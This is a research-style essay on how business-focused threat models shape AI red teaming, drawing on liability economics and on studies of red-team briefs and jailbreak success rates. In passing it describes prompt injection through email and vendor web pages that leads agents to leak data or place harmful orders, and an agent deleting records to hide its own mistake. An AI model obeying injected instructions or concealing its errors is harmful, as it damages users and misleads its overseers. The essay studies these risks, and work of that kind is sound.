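# Do business-focused threat models crowd out catastrophic and societal risks in AI red teaming?

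## What a business-impact threat model is, and what crowding out would mean

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or do harm so that the people responsible for it can find and address its weaknesses. In AI, the system is usually a language model or a product that contains one, and testers usually type prompts until the model produces something it should not, such as a recipe for a poison, a stranger's address or a slur. AI companies cite red teaming as proof of responsibility, and governments have written it into policy. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since rescinded, described AI red teaming as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, such as discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and misuse. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a survey of published exercises and research, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) objected that such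 a broad definition leaves open which risks a team should look for, who should take part and what should happen to the results.

A threat model states who or what could cause harm, by what route, to whom, and how badly. Its core is the choice of which risks to consider, which somebody has to make before testing starts. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives the example of a bank that hires people to break into its own vault. The threat the bank chooses affects what it gives the team, which makes some tests possible and rules out others. If the bank fears cat burglars, it may provide lockpicks and rope. If it fears someone who persuades an employee to open the vault, personnel files are more useful, and lockpicks might even give the intruder away.

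Two of CSET's AI examples show how much threat models can differ. In one, an assistant can read and send a company's email, and an attacker hides instructions in a message so that the assistant forwards private data. The company bears most of that loss. In the other, a general chatbot gives a member of the public false legal advice, the person acts on it, and a court imposes a fine. Testing for either problem counts as red teaming, but the two require different testers and different definitions of failure.

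A business-impact threat model ranks harms by how much they would damage the company that runs the system, while a public-harm threat model ranks them by their total damage to everyone. The same harm can appear in both models but rank differently. Because testers have limited time and money, the ranking largely determines which tests they run.

The chipmaker NVIDIA has published an example of a business-impact threat model in an introduction to its AI red team. The team works under the company's information security function and looks for three high-level kinds of risk: technical (an attacker compromises a system), reputational (a model's behaviour reflects badly on the company) and compliance (a breach of rules leads to fines or a weaker market position). Releasing a model with "a broad societal impact" comes under reputational risk, so societal harm is included but classified by its effect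 on NVIDIA's image. The method also has a "harm and abuse" phase, covering malicious use and biased models, which NVIDIA wants technical staff to consider alongside ordinary vulnerabilities.

### Why the company's losses came first

Red teaming, or testing a plan by playing the enemy, began in the military. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War, the RAND Corporation ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency set up red teams to probe classified systems. Those teams worked for a state, whose losses were at least roughly the public's. Later, red teams also worked for companies, which commissioned attacks on their own networks.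 According to *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025), traditional cyber red teaming is "primarily concerned with harms to organizations", such as economic and reputational harms.

The way a cyber red team takes on a job reinforces that focus. Before any attack, the team and its host (the organisation that owns the system) agree on rules of engagement, which fix the scope, the threat model and the legal limits. In Sinha and colleagues' division of duties, the host decides which threats come first, and the red team puts the host's goals ahead of its own interests. Nobody represents outsiders in that agreement unless the host wants them to. This is not improper, since the host wants the exercise to show what an attacker could do to it.

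AI red teaming took its name and adversarial stance from cyber red teaming, but less of its procedure. Sinha and colleagues draw on a review of 99 papers about AI red teams and 69 about cyber red teams. None of the AI papers reported a pre-engagement stage, when a cyber team and its host would settle the threat model. Sinha and colleagues want AI teams to adopt this practice. They also acknowledge that AI brings dangers that cyber red teaming largely left out: psychological harm to users, help for people who want to attack others, and software that becomes the adversary itself by acting against its developers' intentions. Even so, the first step they recommend to cyber teams is to quantify the "business or mission value" of the AI system's assets. Their advice to consult chemists, virologists or sociologists applies only if the goals of the engagement, which the host sets, include risks in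 those fields.

Some of what AI red teams look for comes from content moderation on social media. Four Microsoft researchers point out in *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) that the two share much the same categories: graphic violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm and misinformation. The platforms often discovered these problems through user complaints and critical press coverage, which have also driven AI red teaming. A list developed this way will probably lean towards harms that can be shown in a screenshot.

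Commercial demand pushes the same way. Business customers want chatbots that do not invent facts, and the first company to supply them could capture the market. Gillespie and colleagues suspect that some harms fall outside "the purview of a commercial organization". They add that outside researchers have too little access to commercial red teams to know which harms those are. Their essay offers informed observations, so it is more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence of what companies leave out.

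### A retailer's agent and the harm it could do

Much depends on whether the company doing the testing develops models, deploys them, or both. A developer trains a model, while a deployer uses a model, usually someone else's, in a product or process. Most retailers only deploy models, but Amazon also develops them. Its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping (called Rufus until May 2026), uses both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Amazon's own Nova models.

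An ordinary retailer might rent a model from a developer and turn it into a customer-service agent that answers questions, looks up orders and pays refunds. The retailer chooses the agent's instructions, the records it can open and the actions it can take. The developer has already decided what the model learned and which requests it refuses. The agent could do harm in at least five ways.

| Kind of harm | What it could look like here | Who bears the loss first |
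|---|---|---|
| Brand harm: damage to the company's reputation | The agent insults a customer or recommends a competitor | The retailer |
| Liability harm: exposure to lawsuits, fines or contract claims | The agent promises a refund that the retailer's policy rules out, or reveals another customer's address | The retailer and the customer |
| Misuse uplift: extra ability for someone who wants to do serious harm | A visitor uses the chat window to get help with a weapon | People with no connection to the retailer |
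| Autonomy risk: the AI system itself acts harmfully, outside what its operators intended or can correct | The agent deletes order records to hide its own mistake | The retailer at first; others if the agent can reach more systems |
| Societal risk: harm spread over many people or institutions | The agent grants fewer refunds to customers who write in a second language | Thousands of customers, a little each |

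Misuse uplift and autonomy risk are catastrophic risks when they could cause mass casualties or comparably extreme damage. Such harm is unlikely to happen through a shop's chatbot, but other companies may connect the same model to laboratories or power grids.

The liability row has a precedent in a case that Gillespie and colleagues cite. In 2024, Air Canada was held responsible for a false claim made by its customer-support chatbot.

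A leak at Sears Home Services, an appliance-repair business, shows that the rows overlap. In *Lessons From A Chatbot Incident*, the security researcher Jeremiah Fowler describes finding three open databases with about 3.7 million of the company's records. They held chat transcripts, call recordings and transcriptions, with names, addresses, emails and phone numbers. One file contained 54,359 complete chat logs, according to Security Magazine's *3.7M Records Exposed, Many Belonging to Sears Home Services* (2026). The leak put customers at risk of fraud, including fraud with cloned voices, and created a legal and reputational problem for the company. Some of the files also revealed the chatbot's internal logic. A business-impact ranking and a public-harm ranking would both put this leak near the top.

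The databases had no password or encryption, so nobody needed to trick the chatbot to read them. A red team that only typed prompts would have missed the databases whichever ranking it used, but a team that examined the whole system might well have found them. NVIDIA's suggested practice scenarios include a storage bucket left open to the public.

When a harm hurts both a company and its customers, a test plan designed to protect the company may also serve the public quite well. The claim of crowding out is more convincing when the company and the public would rank risks differently, which happens when most of the loss falls on people who are neither the company's customers nor likely to sue it. The overlap between business and public risks also makes tests hard to count. Someone who classifies every privacy test as "business" will find more evidence of a business bias than someone who classifies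 them as "public", even if the tests are the same.

A gap in a test plan also means different things for a model's developer and for a retailer that uses the model. What someone could learn from the model about poisoning people depends mainly on its training. A retailer with no chemist on staff would learn little by testing for this, and may reasonably leave the testing to the developer, provided the developer has done it. Unequal refunds, by contrast, can arise from the retailer's own records and rules, which the developer never sees.

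### Omission, displacement and false assurance

People who say that business concerns distort red teaming may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one often gives little support to the others.

The mildest possibility is omission, where the team did not test for a certain harm. Showing omission requires a record of what the team tested and a plausible way this particular system could cause the untested harm. A company's silence is weak evidence because, as Feffer and colleagues acknowledge, firms may run tests that they never publish. Omission also doesn't establish the team's motive. Feffer and colleagues found that in time-limited exercises with crowdworkers, some testers kept returning to the same risk because it was easy to get harmful outputs there. Risks that took more skill to probe may have gone entirely untested. A time limit can produce that gap even if nobody ranks risks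 by corporate losses.

Displacement, or crowding out in the proper sense, means that testing for business harms took effort the team would otherwise have spent testing for another harm. Suppose the retailer pays for 200 hours of testing. The team spends 180 on refund fraud, rude replies and data leaks and 20 on dangerous requests, and it never checks whether the agent treats groups of customers differently. The missing check is an omission. If ranking risks by public harm would have moved 40 of the 180 hours to that check, then the business ranking displaced 40 hours of it. But without the fear of lawsuits and bad press, the retailer might have paid for only 20 hours in all. In that case testing for business harms displaced nothing, and its budget may have paid for the staff and software that made the other tests possible.

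Anyone claiming displacement needs to compare a company's testing with what it would otherwise have done, and to specify whether the alternative is the same budget with different priorities or the budget the company would have if it had no losses of its own to fear. A planning record showing that someone proposed a test and the hours went to another item would be direct evidence. So would a change in testing after a new law, if similar companies not covered by the law did not change theirs. Controlled experiments can isolate part of the mechanism. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the brief, meaning the instructions to the red teamers, and kept the attacker and its method fixed. That design can show whether a brief changes what an attacker finds, but not how a company divides its budget.

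A company gives false assurance when it presents a narrow test as a general one, or lets others take it that way. We can identify this by comparing the test's scope with what the company said about it, without knowing what would have happened otherwise. The bank that tested its vault only against lockpicks and then declared it secure would be giving false assurance, even if it had good reasons to fear burglars most. In their 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues used the phrase "security theater" for appeals to red teaming as a cure for every possible risk.

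False assurance can also pass between companies, even if each describes its own work accurately. For example, a developer might red team a model that cannot issue refunds. A retailer then reads that the model has been red teamed, gives it the ability to issue refunds, and assumes the earlier test covers the new product.

Critics also make the opposite complaint, that attention to catastrophe takes effort away from everyday harm. Sinha and colleagues note that generative AI research has been criticized for dwelling on future risks at the expense of current ones. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2025), which draws on 26 interviews and observation at three public events, mentions a similar worry among elected officials, government staff and civil society groups. Hiring decisions at government AI safety agencies had led them to fear that theoretical risks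 would come ahead of the full range of harms. Testing this complaint requires the same kind of comparison as testing the one about business. Both could be true because they concern different institutions. A retailer might neglect weapons risks while a government institute neglects unfair refunds.

Societal risks could get too little attention in both places, possibly because of how red teams test more than what they prioritize. Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in individual models and overlook what emerges when models, users and their surroundings interact. Unequal refunds are one such harm. They show up only when someone compares thousands of conversations, so a tester who attacks the agent one conversation at a time would miss them under either ranking.

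## The economic argument: whose losses the test plan counts

If the retailer's agent grants fewer refunds to customers who write in a second language, those customers lose money and the retailer saves some. Economists call this an externality, a cost that someone imposes on others without paying for it. A company that ranks risks by its own losses leaves externalities out, even if nobody there is careless or cynical. How far its ranking differs from the public's depends on who bears the loss, whether the company could afford to pay for it, whether anyone could trace the harm to the company, and how easily testers can show results.

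### Harm to strangers

Customers can punish a company in ways that strangers can't. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates accidents that hurt a product's customers from accidents that hurt third parties. In simple economic models, customers who know that a product is dangerous will pay less for it, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even if nobody sues. That reason weakens when customers can't see the danger. It disappears when the victim of a poisoning, carried out with a shop chatbot's help, has never visited the shop. Only liability or regulation can then make the company count the loss. (Trout works for an AI insurance start-up, which did not fund the article.)

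Customers who get fewer refunds could take their business elsewhere, but each sees only one refund decision and cannot know that other people did better.

Third parties may bear a large share of the losses from advanced AI. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, argues that developers and their customers get most of the benefits of more capable systems, while third parties who have no say bear most of the risk. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts over three rounds. The experts judged general-purpose AI developers and governance bodies most responsible for dealing with AI risks, and users and the general public most vulnerable to them. Saeri and colleagues conclude that this mismatch produces misaligned incentives. The survey supports the premise of the economic argument, but it records expert opinion and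 doesn't show how any company behaves.

### Harm larger than the company

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm to strangers, but only up to what the company owns. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) shows that someone with $30,000 treats an accident that creates $100,000 of liability the same as one that creates $30,000, because either would take everything.

In the model, *x* is the cost of taking care, *p(x)* is the probability of an accident (which falls as care increases), *L* is the harm and *y* is the company's assets. The public does best when *x + p(x)L* is as small as possible. Suppose a company must pay for any harm it causes, cares only about its average losses and owns less than *L*. It can lose no more than *y*, so it minimises *x + p(x)y* instead. A retailer with $50 million that could contribute to $100 billion of harm would stop spending on care once another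 dollar lowered the probability of an accident by less than one in 50 million. The public would gain from further spending until another dollar lowered that probability by less than one in 100 billion.

The cap also encourages companies to take on projects they should avoid. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause losses in the billions. More careful testing would not correct the decision to build the plant.

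The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a company that took proper care owes nothing. Because care then removes the liability instead of only making it less likely, a company whose assets fall somewhat short of the possible harm still has enough reason to be careful. But if its assets are a tiny fraction of the harm, proper care may cost more than the company could expect to lose by neglecting it.

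*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies Shavell's reasoning to AI legal services, which often come from early-stage companies with little money. Many of these providers also limit their liability in their terms of service, which may reduce a user's claim even when the company could pay it in full. Trout cites studies of environmental liability, including one on drilling, as evidence that limited assets change behaviour. The article also notes a complication from work by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric. A bankrupt firm loses its future profits as well as its current assets, so a firm that mainly fears a ruinous lawsuit may take more care than Shavell's model implies, while one more afraid of running out of revenue may take even less care than the model implies.

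### Harm that nobody can trace

A company with plenty of money can still avoid paying for harm if nobody connects the harm to it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that scholars had treated the injurer who cannot pay and the injurer who is never found as one problem, and they propose separating the two. The distinction matters because requiring a company to hold more assets does not make it pay for harm that no court will attribute to it.

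AI agents make it harder to attribute harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent that places a harmful order forty times before anyone looks. The contributing causes were a vendor's web page, the retrieval step that let the page in, the model that followed it, the agent's authority to order and the slow review cycle. Without a record of the agent's decisions and actions, nobody could divide the blame, and there would be no basis for assigning liability. In theory, a court doesn't need to be certain who caused the harm. *Uncertainty Over Causation and The Determination of Civil Liability* (Shavell, 1983) showed that making each party liable in proportion to the probability that it caused the harm leads to ideal behaviour, but someone still has to bring the case and estimate the probabilities.

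For many societal risks, nobody will bring a liability claim. Weil thinks AI-assisted misinformation or election interference is unlikely to lead to one. Small losses spread over many people are also hard to bring claims over, because no single customer has enough at stake to hire a lawyer or enough data to prove a pattern.

### Effort that follows the score

Even if the retailer's managers adopted the public's ranking, their testers might drift away from it. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied what happens when an employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Their leading example is a proposal to pay teachers by pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing. In the model, the harder a task is to measure, the weaker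 the employer should make the rewards for other tasks that compete with it for the worker's attention. A flat wage can be the best contract even when some tasks can be measured well.

Red teaming has the same structure. A tester can count abusive replies within hours and have a screenshot of each. Showing that an agent treats groups of customers unequally may take months of records, and the statistics may still be disputed. Testers judged by the number of failures they find will look for abusive replies. The crowdworkers Feffer and colleagues describe behaved similarly, returning repeatedly to the easiest risk. A government institute that scored its testers by successful attacks could expect the same behavior, even with no corporate losses to prevent.

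This is also the only one of the four causes that leads directly to displacement. External costs, limited assets and poor tracing explain why a company would not pay for a test, but they do not imply that its other tests used up the money. In their main analysis, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the worker's cost depends only on total effort across all tasks, so rewarding one task pulls effort away from others. The theory cannot establish whether tests for different harms compete in this way.

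### Five risks in two orders

In an invented example that shows how the causes combine, a retailer with $50 million in assets considers five risks from its AI customer-service agent over one year. Company loss covers the retailer's fines, compensation and lost business. Total harm covers everyone's losses, minus whatever one company gains at another's expense.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Company loss if it happens | Total harm if it happens | Expected company loss (rank) | Expected total harm (rank) |
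|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leak | 0.05 | $20 million | $40 million | $1.0 million (1) | $2 million (2) |
| Offensive reply | 0.2 | $2 million | $0.2 million | $0.4 million (2) | $0.04 million (5) |
| Wrong advice | 0.1 | $3 million | $5 million | $0.3 million (3) | $0.5 million (4) |
| Help to a mass-casualty attack | 0.00001 | $50 million, with a one-in-ten chance of being traced | $100 billion | $50 (4) | $1 million (3) |
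| Diffuse harm to users | 0.5 | $0 | $10 million | $0 (5) | $5 million (1) |

Each expected figure is the probability multiplied by the loss. For the attack, the retailer would lose everything it owns, but only in the one case in ten where investigators trace the help to its chat window: 0.00001 × 0.1 × $50 million = $50. That would not pay a chemist for an hour. The expected harm to everyone is 20,000 times larger. (The $100 billion is also one of the markers that Saeri and colleagues used for a catastrophic outcome.)

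The data leak ranks near the top for both the retailer and the public. The two rankings differ most on diffuse harm, which is last for the retailer and first for the public. The offensive reply ranks higher for the retailer than for the public. It costs the retailer more than it costs society because most of the $2 million the retailer loses is business that its competitors gain.

The retailer's limited assets do more than poor tracing to make the attack look unimportant to it. If investigators traced every attack, the retailer's expected loss would rise only from $50 to $500. If they still traced only one attack in ten but the retailer could pay in full, its expected loss would be $100,000.

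Nobody can measure a probability like 0.00001, yet the ranking of risks by harm to the public depends on it. The attack would rank first, with an expected harm of $10 million, if the probability were ten times higher, and fourth if it were a tenth as high. The retailer's ranking hardly depends on the estimate, because the yearly probability would have to reach 6% before the retailer's expected loss from the attack matched that from wrong advice.

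Ranking tests, rather than risks, also requires estimating how much harm each test would remove, since some large harms are hard to reduce. Suppose two tests cost the same, and one would halve the offensive replies while the other would remove a tenth of the diffuse harm. The first would save the retailer $200,000 and the public $20,000, while the second would save the retailer nothing and the public $500,000. But if the second test could remove only a thousandth of the diffuse harm, it would save the public $5,000, and the first would be the better buy for both the retailer and the public.

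### What the developer may already have done

The retailer can answer that keeping weapons advice out of a model is the developer's job. Research on liability gives this answer some support. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) cites several analyses in which developers tend to be the "least-cost avoiders" of AI harm, meaning they can prevent it more cheaply than anyone else.

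Suppose the developer has already removed 99% of the attack risk. The yearly probability falls to 0.0000001 and the expected total harm falls from $1 million to $10,000, which moves the attack from third place to last in the public ranking. The retailer's own expected loss falls to 50 cents. A retailer that ignores the attack is now roughly following the public ranking.

Diffuse harm from the retailer's own refund rules still costs the public $5 million and the retailer nothing. So the division of labour can excuse a deployer for leaving out catastrophic risks, but it is a much weaker excuse for leaving out societal ones.

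The reply also depends on a fact about the developer that the retailer may be unable to check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies along the AI supply chain share so little information that it is hard to judge which risks are most likely or most serious, especially for downstream effects on society.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models whether the market would pay a developer to do safety work for its customers. One developer supplies a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. Both the developer and the firms can invest in safety, for instance by collecting training data through red teaming. The developer's work helps every firm, and each firm reduces its own safety work by the amount it receives. If a firm wants 100 units of safety and the developer's work gives it 60, the firm adds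 40. If the developer's work gives it 120, the firm adds nothing. A firm that does little testing of its own may therefore still have a safe product.

The developer may still invest too little in safety. Firms will pay more for a safer model, but they bargain over fees, so the developer gets only part of the value it creates. Tsoy finds this underinvestment for harms that cost companies money, such as fines and lost reputation, and leaves catastrophic risk out of the analysis.

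For catastrophic risk, the payment would be far smaller. Suppose 1,000 retailers like the one in the example use the same model, and their risks simply add up. (They might not, because an attacker refused by one chatbot could try another.) Removing 99% of the attack risk would be worth $990 million a year to the public. It would save each retailer $49.50, so together they would pay at most $49,500. A developer needs another reason to do this work, such as a law, its own convictions or its own exposure.

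Exposure to liability may give the largest developers a good reason to test. Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. On mid-2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, while many start-ups could not. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars could even pay for the damage from the $100 billion attack in the example. If one in ten such attacks were traced, the developer would count $100,000 of expected loss for each retailer, compared with the $50 that the retailer counted. That is still only a tenth of the expected harm, but it is enough to justify serious testing when many retailers use the same model.

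Trout nevertheless concludes that the race for market share matters more than limited assets. Reducing everyday errors improves a company's product, but preventing a rare disaster gives it no dependable advantage over its rivals. The evidence that catastrophic risks are actually neglected is weaker than this reasoning. It includes press reports that leading developers rushed tests for dangerous capabilities, and a survey in which about 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have more priority. When the question also listed biased AI as an example, fewer respondents chose "much more". Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected, but it could equally mean that respondents cared less about bias.

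Some harms would exceed the assets of any developer. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for compensation to be feasible. Better safety research would help with these risks, including autonomy risk, but a developer that pays for it can't easily stop competitors from using the results. Weil therefore expects markets to supply too little of this research, however much each company has to lose.

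### Shared tools and larger budgets

Work on business harms may make tests for other harms cheaper, contrary to Holmstrom and Milgrom's simplifying assumption. If a company builds software that sends an agent thousands of hostile prompts to check for abusive replies, it can use the same software to send requests for weapons advice. The logs it keeps for refund disputes are also the records needed to compare refunds across groups of customers.

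Shared software can send a question about nerve agents, but the company still needs somebody who can tell whether the answer would work. There is also a danger that the shared part of the work removes only the visible accidents. In a discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Weil concedes that liability could push AI companies to eliminate small, compensable accidents without doing much about catastrophe. Those accidents would otherwise have served as warnings.

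Budgets can also grow, since the retailer's expected losses of $1.7 million a year are the reason to hire testers at all. A company that funds every test worth more to it than it costs has no reason to cancel one when it adds another. One test displaces another only when both need something that money can't quickly expand, perhaps the few specialists who understand a risk or the weeks left before a launch. Competition can also limit spending. In Tsoy's model, rivalry leads firms to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, but it also reduces the profits that pay for that spending, so total investment can fall.

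### What the argument predicts

If companies test to avoid their own losses, we would expect deployers' test plans to concentrate on leaks, offensive replies and wrong advice, and rarely to mention weapons or slow, widespread harm. We would also expect large developers to test much more for catastrophic misuse than deployers do. If they don't, the retailer is wrong to claim that the developer has taken care of it. Small developers with little to lose would test less for such misuse than large ones, unless the law or their own convictions led them to do more.

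If the economic argument is right, we would expect both developers and deployers to test little for diffuse societal harm, because it is hard to trace and nobody upstream can remove all of it. Extensive testing for this harm by companies under no legal or commercial pressure would be evidence against the argument.

If measurability shapes test plans, harms that software can score automatically should get more tests than equally serious harms that need long studies or expert judgement, at public institutes as well as companies. This imbalance should be smaller where separate people handle the hard-to-measure work, as Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend.

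All these patterns could appear without displacement, so showing displacement requires a stricter test. If it occurs, testers told to focus on brand harm should find fewer other harms when time and staff are fixed. If the budget grows to cover the extra business testing, the other tests should continue. And if a new rule makes companies pay for harm to outsiders, their testing should shift towards that harm, especially at companies with enough assets for the penalty to deter them.

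## Experiments on how instructions shape what red teamers find

No published experiment seems to have directly tested whether red teamers told to look for brand harm find fewer harms of other kinds. The closest is the 2026 study by Feffer and colleagues, which varied only the brief given to the attackers. But the attackers were AI models, and the study did not compare a focus on a company's losses with a focus on the public's. Studies with human red teamers are either small or compare exercises that differed in much more than the brief.

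### How much briefs vary

Before running any attacks, Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 published exercises and methods. People carried out 38 of them, and software carried out the other 190. The briefs varied along thirteen dimensions. Four concern the text of the brief: how specific a domain it names, how long it is, whether it gives examples and whether it defines harm. The other nine concern the exercise: who takes part, what they attack and through which interface, what they may not do, whether they also judge the results, how success is measured, what form the reports take, how much time there is, whether testers work at the same time, and what they get in return.

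The instructions given to red teamers vary widely. One brief told crowdworkers only to make the AI behave badly, while others set out a taxonomy of harms with criteria for each. Time limits ran from thirty minutes to two weeks. Briefs for people often listed forbidden actions, whereas briefs for AI attackers commonly told them to ignore ethical constraints. Two teams that report testing the same chatbot for the same harm may therefore have followed instructions with almost nothing in common.

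### Forty-five briefs for one attacker

The simulation started from five briefs that organisations had given to people. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to get offensive and harmful replies from an assistant (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*). Meta asked for hate speech, personal attacks and profanity, and researchers at the South Korean university KAIST asked for stereotypes. The security company Gray Swan set a test of computer networks, and the UK AI Security Institute ran a contest to break AI agents.

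A language model rewrote each brief to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, and changed little else. For physical harm, the low-detail version named any physical harm, the medium version named loss of life, and the high version named loss of life and gave instructions for making the poison ricin as an example. This produced 45 versions of the five briefs.

The attacker, a freely downloadable model called GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each version. The prompts failed when sent unchanged, so the researchers refined them over several rounds with a standard method called PAIR. They sent 22,500 attacks to five target models, and 20,812 gave a valid result. Another model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, rated each reply from 1 to 10. The attack success rate is the share of attacks whose replies were rated 6 or higher.

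| Harm named in the brief | Low detail | Medium detail | High detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Autonomy" harm | 19.2% | 18.9% (copyright) | 15.3% (a long passage from one novel) |
| Physical harm | 14.6% | 13.1% (loss of life) | 12.5% (making ricin) |
| Psychological harm | 20.7% | 16.0% (self-harm) | 22.7% (one method of self-harm) |
| All three | 18.3% | 16.1% | 17.3% |

Feffer and colleagues use "autonomy" harm to mean people losing the ability or right to make their own decisions and control their identity or output. They took the term from *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* by Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024). In one rewritten brief, the testers' task was to make the AI override its user's choices. In the medium- and high-detail briefs under this heading, it was to elicit copyright violations. The study therefore did not test the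 risk of AI systems acting on their own.

The copyright briefs also complicate the comparison between levels of detail, because adding detail changed the harm from an AI taking over someone's decisions to an AI writing a chapter of a novel. For physical harm, the success rate probably fell as briefs became more detailed because models' safeguards are strongest against the deadliest requests. On GLM-5.2, the largest of the five targets, success fell from 13.9% at low detail to about 5% once the brief mentioned loss of life.

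### How much the brief mattered

Among these five models, the kind of harm named in the brief affected attack success nearly as much as the choice of target model did. Feffer and colleagues compared the brief with other influences using odds, the ratio of successful to failed attacks. If 17 attacks in 100 succeed, the odds are 17 to 83, or about 0.20. A typical change in the kind of harm named multiplied the odds by about 1.24, which would raise a 17% success rate to about 20%. A typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31, which would raise it to about 21%.

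That near-tie probably doesn't extend to the strongest models. The researchers repeated the analysis with a sixth target, a proprietary frontier model, which resisted far more of the attacks. With that model included, the spread they report implies that a typical change of target model multiplied the odds by about 5.7. The effects of detail, length, examples and definitions kept the same direction, but the choice of model mattered much more than before.

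Even in the original analysis, those four features explained only about 6% of the variation in whether an attack succeeded. Adding the kind of harm, the source brief and the target model raised this to about 10%.

Briefs with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. Briefs that defined harm had a lower success rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). An example may give the attacker something to imitate, while a formal definition may prompt it to refuse. But the researchers did not assign these features. Only the Anthropic and UK briefs came with examples, and only the Meta and UK briefs came with definitions, so each comparison is between two source briefs and three others that differ in many ways. When the frontier model wrote the attacks, the two effects were statistically significant only if the researchers did not adjust for the source brief.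 The researchers did not assign brief length either. Short and long briefs had higher success rates (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%).

A single judge model was used to classify outputs as harmful, and the success rate does not account for severity. The successes included a branding form for a new energy drink, filled in with Red Bull's name and logo, which might lead to a legal complaint against a company. They also included a story that explained step by step how to extract ricin, which could help someone commit murder.

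The success rate also can't show which harms an attacker misses because its brief is narrow. An attacker with a copyright brief succeeds when it gets a model to copy a novel, whatever else it might have found. That brief crowded out a ricin recipe only if the attacker would have found one with a different brief and the same budget. The prompts that Feffer and colleagues reproduce suggest that a brief only loosely limits what is tried, at least for this attacker. Working from copyright briefs, it also asked how to synthesise LSD and how to make a fake identity document. These are a few selected prompts, so they don't show how often it went outside its brief.

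The study more firmly supports the worry about false assurance. A test that finds little of some harm reflects the testers' instructions as well as the model, and it can't rule out harms that nobody asked them to look for.

### Open briefs and lists with human testers

Evidence from human testers only partly supports the expectation that a list of harms narrows a search and an open brief widens it. In *STAR*, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) gave 225 people briefs that a program had assembled at random. Each brief named a content policy rule for the tester to get the model to break. It could also specify how aggressive to be, what kind of use to imitate and, for hate speech and stereotypes, which race or gender to target.

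The testers produced 8,360 conversations. The researchers compared a sample with samples from two exercises with more open briefs (Anthropic's and one at the hacker convention DEF CON) and with conversations that users of another AI system had flagged as undesirable. They grouped everything into twenty themes. The shares below, calculated from their counts, cover six of those themes.

| Theme | STAR | Anthropic | DEF CON | Flagged by users |
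|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 25% | 4% | 1% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 14% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 1% | 21% | 1% | under 1% |
| Drugs and explosives | 3% | 9% | 1% | 2% |
| Personal and financial data | under 1% | 3% | 13% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 1% | under 1% | 30% |

People with specific briefs mostly found what the briefs directed them toward, while the findings of people with open briefs clustered in other areas. Feffer and colleagues likewise found in their 2024 survey that developers chose broad threat models in the hope of more varied attacks but did not always get them. If a company removes its list of worries from a brief, testers' habits and time limits may simply determine which harms they look for instead.

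However, the three exercises also used different testers and models, so the table can't isolate the effect of the brief. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they compared existing datasets instead of varying the method experimentally. Their own exercise assigned rules at random, and testers noted whether the chatbot had broken any others. Those notes could show how often testers assigned to one harm find another, but the main results don't report this.

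None of the exercises closely matched the failures that users flagged, which often involved ordinary advice or computer code. However, user reports are a poor measure of public harm, because someone who gets help with a weapon has no reason to complain, and a customer who receives a smaller refund than others may never find out.

Examples may steer human red teamers as well as models. Anthropic's open brief suggested four things to try, including stereotypes about other cultures, help with robbing a bank and the views of extremists. In a sample of about 3% of the attacks, Ganguli and colleagues found that discrimination, hate speech and violence were among the most common themes, while terrorism, self-harm and child abuse were less common. This pattern resembles the suggestions, but there was no comparison group with different ones. Convenience could also explain it, since some workers finished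 more tasks by reusing a fill-in-the-blank request for insults and changing only the target and the first letter.

Evidence from outside red teaming makes it plausible that the examples in instructions influence what red teamers find. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) examined the instructions for 14 datasets written by crowdworkers. On average, 72.7% of the examples in a set of instructions shared the same word pattern, which was usually short enough for workers to notice and copy.

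The limits of a narrow brief can carry over to later tests that use different instructions. Meta's brief on hate speech, insults and profanity produced a collection of conversations called Bot-Adversarial Dialogue. According to the survey by Feffer and colleagues, developers have used such collections to train the classifiers that flag offensive replies in automated red teaming. Those classifiers cover only certain kinds of offensive reply.

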